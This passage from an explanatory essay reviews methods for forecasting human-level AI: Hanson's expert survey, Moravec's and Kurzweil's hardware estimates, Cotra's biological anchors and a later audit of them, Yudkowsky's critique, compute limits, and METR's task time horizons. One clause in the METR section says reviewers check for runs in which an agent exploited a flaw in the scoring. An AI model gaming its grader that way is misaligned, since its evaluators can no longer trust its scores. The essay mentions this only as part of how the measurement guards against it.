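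This way of estimating progress works only if computing power is what holds AI back. Researchers who lacked some essential idea could still fail with 10^76 operations. Hanson can't easily make this objection, however. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he agrees that better hardware makes better software possible, because many approaches can't be tried until computing is cheap enough.

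### Diminishing returns

Hanson's other writing suggests that he would answer with diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so resources have to grow exponentially to keep progress steady. Hanson's *Lognormal Jobs* applies this to automation. If the computing power needed to automate a job varies widely across jobs, over many factors of ten, then each tenfold gain in computing lets machines do roughly the same number of additional jobs. Exponential growth in computing therefore displaces workers at a steady rate.

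That assumption would explain why progress was steady while computing power grew rapidly. The total is still absurd, because the same assumption implies that each further 5% requires a thousand times more computing power. If the growth in computing stops first, as it must well before 10^76, the steady pace ends too and the method no longer gives a date.

The assumed spread of job requirements is also doubtful. People do all their jobs with the same kind of brain, so many jobs may need similar amounts of computing and become automatable close together. Hanson accepts that automation may therefore come in bursts and lulls, but he expects a fairly steady rate over the long run.

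### The forecast of 2150 and the present boom

Hanson's own date for human-level AI is earlier than his survey implies. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he puts his median at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and says he is "pretty sure" it won't come within thirty years. He points to the impressive demonstrations of past decades, which drew him into AI research in the 1980s, and to the tiny share of world income that goes to AI compared with human workers, rather than calculating a date from the survey.

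Hanson thinks the present boom will end as earlier ones did. He wrote in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (December 2016) that the new prediction methods were useful mainly on rare, large problems and couldn't transform the world economy within two decades. To the extent that the boom depended on such hopes, he wrote, it "must soon bust". He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that booms come roughly every thirty years and that the latest was probably past its peak. Both judgements about timing were wrong, because the boom has grown enormously since.

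His economic claim has done better so far. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology", he makes much the same case as Narayanan and Kapoor, with steam and personal computers as further examples. But he also writes that he doesn't need to follow the technical details closely to see the big picture, which is hard to reconcile with his reason for trusting his survey, that the respondents knew the details.

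### The answers in 2026

If progress had continued at the veterans' pace, analogical reasoning would now be about 8.5% of the way to human ability and language between 15% and 33%. Those figures are much too low.

Mitchell's early work on analogy used letter-string puzzles, such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" In an informal trial in the early 2020s, an OpenAI language model solved nine out of ten such puzzles. Models have since found new proofs of famous conjectures, which would be surprising if they had less than a tenth of the human ability to apply an idea from one setting to another.

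In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that machine translation and speech recognition had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Models now answer difficult questions in most academic subjects. Cardie, whose field was natural language processing, gave an estimate of 20%, the most optimistic figure short of "already there", and even that was far too pessimistic about the next thirteen years.

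Hanson's own area is harder to check. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models are about six months behind them. Forecasting elections is only loosely related to the problems that people at the 2012 conference worked on. Still, a pace of 5–10% in twenty years would have covered only 8.5–17% of the distance by now, which is difficult to reconcile with AI equalling or beating the best human forecasters.

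Some estimates can't be checked because it isn't clear what they refer to. Timothy Meese, who estimated 5%, studies early visual processing in humans, so he may have been rating how well scientists understand human vision. Husfeldt's "under 0.5%" looks badly wrong if he meant explanations that people can follow, which language models routinely produce. It looks much less wrong if he meant accurate accounts of how a system reached its answer.

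Robotics fits the slow estimates best. Robots can pick many kinds of goods in warehouses, but the care and household robots that Brooks watches for have still not appeared. Nobody can say whether grasping has covered 2% of the distance or 30%. The ranking of the fields has held up better than the percentages, because Cardie gave language the highest figure among the fields still short of human level, while Dollar's figure for grasping was near the bottom. Dollar also told Hanson that progress in grasping was speeding up, which the division by 1% does not account for.

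## Extrapolating computing power toward the brain's

Hanson's respondents judged AI's progress by what its programs could do. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked instead at the computers those programs ran on, and concluded that they were too weak for anyone to have expected much. If he was right, decades of disappointing results are weak evidence about what stronger computers will make possible, and a forecaster might estimate when human-level AI will arrive by working out when computers will match the brain's computing power.

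### Moravec's explanation of the early failures

Moravec came to this view while working on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s. In an essay first written in 1976, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that every second the human visual system does the equivalent of applying 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the time, took 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). Allowing for shortcuts, he estimated that it was 100,000 to a million times too slow. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, and complained that his colleagues had stopped mentioning it, partly because they feared for their funding.

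Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Moravec gave the fullest version of his explanation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). From 1960 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so researchers used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By 1990 they could buy 1 MIPS for $1,000. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read printed text, recognise continuous speech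 and steer vehicles across the country.

On this account, the failures of 1960 to 1990 amount to one experiment repeated for thirty years with the same inadequate computing power. Under Davidson's method, which counts each 1% increase in computing power as a trial, that period would contain hardly any trials. This is a good reason not to treat each of those years as fresh evidence that human-level AI is hard.

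Moravec's explanation that computers were too weak fits the long stall in neural networks, but not the failure of expert systems, which lacked rules rather than computing power. McCarthy was also partly right, since researchers still had to invent the methods that used the extra power. Moravec gave good reasons to think that weak computers were enough to cause failure, but AI might still need more than powerful computers to succeed.

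### The dates that Moravec and Kurzweil gave

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function he thought people understood best. It makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

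The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, Moravec compared Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a purpose-built machine. The comparison supports his estimate only weakly, because he had no independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency.

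His estimates rose over the years, and the dates depended on what sort of machine he had in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation:

| Estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in ten years with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
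| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 home computer before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer in 2023 |

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second by 2010, and several had done so by the early 2000s. People often cite the book as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010, but a summary from the Social Science Research Council gives his forecast for human equivalence as "within forty years," or by 2028. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* predicted robots with human-level intelligence by about 2040, and neither date has passed.

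Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast looks very good. A gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 does roughly 8 × 10^13 operations a second, close to his figure for the brain. Kurzweil's figure is about 250 times the card's speed. Because their estimates of the brain differ by a factor of 200, forecasters who agreed about how quickly computers were improving could be right or badly wrong about the hardware, depending on which estimate they trusted.

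Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, which is now about three years away. The date no longer looks eccentric, given that Lifland's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But powerful AI did not require the $1,000 computer. Moravec had argued that nobody would devote a $20 million machine to developing one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. Companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model because they can then run many copies of it. Moravec had noticed that learned skills could be copied from one robot to another, but he did not see how valuable this would be.

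Moravec did better at predicting the order in which computers would gain abilities. He compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 2026 computers had largely mastered theorem proving, but household robots had still not appeared.

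Matching the brain's speed turned out to be the wrong threshold, though, because a system that learns has to be trained first, and training takes far more computation than answering one question. A child also has to learn, so one could instead count the computation a brain does over thirty years. That is about 10^9 seconds, so Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second implies 10^23 operations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about that much in 2020, and companies have since used more than a thousand times as much for a single model. If this were the right comparison, human-level AI should have arrived some time ago.

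### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful forecast of this kind for "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model has three steps.

First, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several quantities from biology, her "anchors":

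- the computation a brain does while a person grows up
- the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, more than 10^40 operations
- the cost of training a neural network with about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes
- the cost of training a neural network about as large as a brain, with versions for short, medium and long tasks

The last of these had most of the weight in her average. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each word-fragment of training text. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and was trained on 3 × 10^11 fragments, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly one per synapse in a brain, trained on 10^13 examples would need about 2 × 10^28, or some 60,000 times as many. If the system has to work for an hour instead of a second before anyone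 can tell whether it did well, each example becomes 3,600 times as long, and the total rises to about 6 × 10^31.

Second, she projected what developers would be able to buy each year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and in her model it is the product of three things:

money spent on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gains in algorithmic efficiency

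She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Third, she found the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. If the requirement is *R*, the amount available today is *E*, and effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, the wait is

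log(R / E) / log(g)

Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If effective compute triples every year, reaching that level takes 6 / 0.477 ≈ 12.6 years. If it grows tenfold every year, it takes 6 years. Mistaking one growth rate for the other therefore shifts the forecast by 6.6 years. A thousandfold error in the estimate of required compute shifts it less, by 6.3 years at the slower rate and 3 years at the faster one.

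After weighting the anchors, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Her own median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She said she changed her forecast mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events.

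### What an audit of the model found

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, February 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. It relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model, which Davidson (2023) built on Cotra's in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox used data from Epoch AI that neither Cotra nor Davidson had when they made their forecasts.

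| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is what the other two figures in its column imply.)

Alexander found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices had been close, even though the giant data centres built since were only a projection in 2020. Her large error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. She also left out a smaller factor, that developers now run their chips for longer on each training run.

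Cotra had based that estimate mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that label images. The best program of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because she thought gains would come faster on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested nearly the reverse, that progress is slow on an easy task, where people have already found most of the efficiency gains, and much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

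If Cotra had kept the study's figure of a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7 times a year, her forecast growth in effective compute would have risen to about 4.7 times a year, still less than half of what occurred. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Sources besides Epoch AI also support the faster rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, which range from about three to four times a year. However, people define algorithmic progress fairly broadly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques, so the term covers nearly every way a developer might get the same ability from less computation.

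By a rough calculation, the correction moves the date about ten years earlier. Alexander describes Cotra's model as requiring computing power to grow by about twelve factors of ten from GPT-3. At 3.6 times a year, that takes 21.6 years, until around 2042. (Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, until about 2032.

Alexander reports that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but by Crox's own breakdown, the new growth rates moved the model's date only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used this to cut the training requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. His central scenario also assumed that growth in computing would slow, and it still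 reached full automation by the end of 2028. He gave 2030 as the mean, with an aggressive scenario of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035.

The 2.5% is an impression of how far AI has come, like the answers to Hanson's survey, but its imprecision matters less here because the model works with factors of ten. If the true figure for 2024 was 1%, the requirement rises by a factor of five at most, which growth would cover in less than a year.

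Two readers had nearly identified the flaw in the original model years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it depended mostly on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and mentioned almost in passing that its algorithm forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was too confident because it used single values where it should have used a range. That criticism was fair, because Cotra's method gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as those many forecasters now favour.

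The audit checked the growth rates, which people can measure, but it could not check how much computation human-level AI needs, because nobody will know that until someone builds it. The new date of 2030 matches many forecasters' current opinions, but it could still be wrong for a reason that is not yet apparent.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from Moravec to Cotra's employers.

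He argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but he had no graph of the second and knew almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either one is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

Yudkowsky thought that biology can't be used to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need, because brains and computers use their resources so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing operations was no better. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to work in parallel, whereas a chip performs billions of steps one after another.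 A chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them in sequence, but the reverse is often impossible, so a good design might need far fewer operations than a brain.

Yudkowsky also said that such estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so later methods will probably need less computation than any known today. In 2006 somebody calculated that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and presented this as a reason to expect AI to arrive late. Yudkowsky thought at the time that the number was absurdly high, although he did not foresee which more efficient method would replace evolution's.

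Cotra's model assumed that AI methods would need steadily less computing power, but Yudkowsky doubted that this could stand in for new ideas. Her rate implied that AI methods had become about fifty times more efficient since 2006. If that were the only improvement, someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. He did not believe this. He suspected that uncertainty about the rate had let the model arrive at a familiar answer. According to an old joke that he credits to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra had written in 2020 that it would probably come around 2050.

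The joke only partly fits these forecasters. Kurzweil's 2029 was thirty years away when he chose it. But in the 1970s Moravec predicted human-level AI in ten years, and in 1999 in about forty, while Cotra's estimate fell from thirty years to eighteen within two years. Yudkowsky's own record is no better. In 1999, aged 19, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and AI that would start improving itself in 2020.

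### The replies, and the comparison with expert opinion

Cotra's defenders replied that the model was more useful for setting bounds than for predicting the exact date. If a wasteful method would work and people could afford it by 2050, a more efficient method could only bring the date forward. This answers the complaint that real AI would use a different design, but it also implies that 2050 was probably too late an estimate, which was most of Yudkowsky's argument.

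Alexander replies that events have supported the assumption behind the model. AI has improved since 2020 mostly through more effective compute, at measurable rates. The largest surprise, which became clear around 2024, was that models improve a lot when they use more computation to answer. Alexander doesn't think that counts as the sort of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Some of his critics think it does, because a cheap new technique gave developers progress that would have taken years of growth in training runs. Both sides have a case, but neither would call this change as large as the one from the methods of 2006 to those of 2021.

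Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and he had identified the parameter that failed. But his argument gave readers in 2021 only a reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, with no way to estimate a better date. Users of her spreadsheet could have changed one line when better data arrived.

Cotra's defenders can also point out that careful people without a model did worse. In large surveys in 2016 and 2022, AI researchers gave median dates for HLMI around 2060, later than Cotra's date for transformative AI. The clearest comparison comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. They also forecast some of the quantities that Cotra used, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that putting those forecasts into her model gives a chance of about 35% by 2070.

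The superforecasters also underestimated the inputs. Their forecasts implied that the most expensive training run of about 2025 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million to train GPT-4.5, which came out early that year. Cotra's figure was two to three times that estimate, and the superforecasters' was less than a tenth of it.

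Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so the comparison of dates could still change. Cotra's estimate of 2050 would look good again if progress stalled for twenty years. But on the quantities we can already check, extrapolating a trend was more accurate than the judgement of forecasters with excellent records on other subjects.

### How fast computing power is growing now

The growth rates that Cotra underestimated may not last either. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. The largest training runs have grown faster, at 3.6 times a year. If that gap persists, they can keep growing at that rate only if their share of the world's new AI chips grows about 1.4 times each year.

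If growth in the compute used by the largest training runs slows to 2.5 times a year while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute will grow 7.5 times a year. A million-fold gap would then take 6.9 years to close instead of 5.8. If algorithmic progress also slowed to the rate Cotra assumed, closing it would take 11.7 years.

Money is the first limit people argue about. Crox found that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it would rise from $400 million in 2024 to $300 billion in a little over seven years. That is about 1% of American GDP, the ceiling in Cotra's model. Crox expects money to become a limit sooner, around 2030, because companies also have to pay for the computers that run the models for customers. He doubts that investors would go much further unless human-level AI seemed very close.

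He thinks energy would stop the growth of training runs first, at around 10^29 operations, about a thousand times what GPT-4.5 needed. At the recent pace, developers would reach that size in 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre now operating, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip production and training data would become limits at around 10^30 operations, and the speed at which chips can exchange data would become one at about 10^31. If growth didn't slow, training runs would reach each of these limits less than two years after the one before.

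Developers have also warned of a nearer limit. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the computation for reinforcement learning at the rate at that time for only another one or two years, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work. That period is now nearly over. Progress has not visibly slowed, and METR estimates that its pace at Anthropic has doubled, so either the limit has not yet taken effect or other improvements have made up for it.

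If the limits take hold around 2030, the choice of anchor matters again. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it increases by a little over ten orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2030, which leaves a bit less than two of Cotra's twelve. If training runs then stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers would cover the rest in under four years. At Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, that would take fifteen years. Someone who thinks the requirement is a thousand times lower would expect human-level AI before any of these limits took effect, while someone who thinks it is a thousand times higher could reasonably expect to wait for decades.

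## Extrapolating test scores and the length of tasks AI can do

A forecast based on computing power needs a guess about how much of it human-level AI requires. Forecasters can avoid that guess by extrapolating AI systems' test scores instead, but they then have to decide what kind of curve the scores follow and what score would count as human-level AI.

### Projecting a score that can't pass 100%

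Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while the questions are too hard, climb quickly once models can solve some of them, and flatten out near 100%. Forecasters who extend a straight line through the early scores will expect the climb too late, and those who assume exponential growth will soon predict scores above 100%.

The usual solution is to convert each score into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and project the logarithm of the odds. A score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve in the score. Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, also gives a reason to expect a straight line. It treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question, so if ability grows steadily,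 the log-odds do too. This is only roughly true of a benchmark's total score, because its questions vary in difficulty.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 10% in a year. The odds have gone from 1 to 49 to 1 to 9, which is a factor of 5.4. The three methods then give very different forecasts:

| Year | Same gain in points | Same multiple of the score | Same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
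| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 26% | 250% | 77% |
| 4 | 34% | Meaningless | 95% |

In March 2025 there were no good benchmarks for remote office work or robotics, and Erdil thought AI would have done very badly on them if they had existed. A straight line through those scores might have put success decades or even centuries away, which he considers clearly unreasonable. Extrapolating in log-odds is only a limited help here, because log-odds magnify small errors near zero. If the first score in the example had been 1% instead of 2%, the forecast for year 2 would be 55% instead of 38%.

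Test scores are also hard to extrapolate once a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly. The few remaining questions then decide the result, and some of them may be faulty. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 95%, and the flat line looks like a slowdown in AI. Leaked questions inflate scores. If a quarter of the questions and answers are in the training data, a model able to solve 40% of the questions will score about 55%, and the extra 15 points look like progress.

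When a benchmark saturates, developers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who might have projected speech recognition scores to 2015, but couldn't have used them to predict that reading comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. Measuring a long trend requires a scale that fits both easy and hard tests.

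### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale is the time a task takes a person. It introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which combined three sets of tasks in software engineering and AI research. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 16 hours. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
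2. An AI agent with suitable tools attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a straight line in log-odds, this time against the logarithm of task length. In the notation of METR (2026), *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

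1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *β* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. This is why the two figures for one model can be so far apart.

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each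 do one.

### From the first result to the latest

The 2025 paper reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives later estimates for models before and after o3: four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

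In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 instead of 14 that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but the recent one became shorter:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old scores for models before 2023 |
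| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. So replacing some tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth, although the models were the same or nearly the same. METR said the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

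METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that the larger suite was also nearly saturated. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left too few failures to set an upper limit. Near saturation, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March METR (2026) removed a penalty it had mistakenly included in fitting the curve, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

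METR then built longer tasks, and on November 20 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every 3.6 months.

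That is about 110 days, near the fast end of the January range of 107 to 161 days. The new figure is not much more reliable than the old one, because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Version 1.1 had the same weakness for its 31 longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

### How far away a month-long task is

Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. The number of doublings needed is

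log2(167 / 3.1) = log2(53.9) ≈ 5.75

The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 21 months | February 2028 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 5.3 months (slow end of the January range) | 30 months | November 2028 |
| 7 months (the 2025 paper) | 40 months | September 2029 |

The starting point matters less. The investor and author Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours. Starting there would remove about a third of a doubling, or one and a half months at the four-month rate. Changing the target to a task that takes a person a year matters much more, because it requires another 3.6 doublings, which add 14 months at the four-month rate and 25 months at the seven-month rate.

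All of this assumes that the growth stays exponential. METR considered fitting an S-curve to the horizons themselves, but found no slowdown in the data. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The horizon may well have a ceiling, but no one can tell from the chart where it is.

### The long-run average or the recent rate

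The 19-month gap between the fastest and slowest rows of the table comes entirely from how much of the past the forecaster includes. Hanson's veterans and the newcomers to their field had the same disagreement, with worse data, about whether the recent pace would last.

The first estimate of a speed-up rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong. After version 1.1 came out, the same post estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the speed-up to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

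Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to make this choice for a forecast in January 2026 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, which meant roughly one doubling every five months, a compromise between the two rates. She gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, its horizon falls at about her 80th percentile, though METR measured it on different tasks.

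Lee was right to warn in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Without an upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6, nobody could tell a real jump from noise. That model came out 14 months after o1. The estimate that it can do 12-hour tasks implies that task length doubled every 3.4 months, but the ends of the estimate's interval imply a doubling time between 2.1 and 4.7 months. Even 4.7 months is faster than the long-run average.

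Evidence from outside METR's tasks also comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen nearly twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before. The index has no natural unit, so it shows a change of pace more clearly than what models can do. METR found a further speed-up at Anthropic after October 2025, by a factor of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3). The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old pace.

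The recent rate looks like the better guide for the next year or so. It has lasted more than two years and shows up on different tests, and the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by November. It is a weaker guide to 2029, because growth in computing power may have run into limits of money and energy by then. The long-run average is no more reliable for such dates, since the same limits could push growth below it. Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking as AI takes over more of the research, but their models need assumptions that go beyond extrapolating past trends.

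### Whether every doubling is the same size

A projection of 5.75 doublings assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They replaced the straight line relating the log-odds of success to the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve shared by all the AIs, which predicted success better on held-out data.

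The curve relating task length to difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the start of the flat stretch and o1 just past the end of it, so some of the rapid growth measured between 2023 and 2024 probably took little improvement in ability. But the length of tasks models can do has kept growing quickly since then, on the steeper part of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding shows that equal proportional increases in task length can take different amounts of improvement. The data are too sparse to show whether the relationship changes again between a week and a month.

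Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons much less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

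An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the rate, because it moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a month-long task by about five months at the four-month rate. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. The post doesn't test for this because doing so would require more data from METR.

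### What score human-level AI would get

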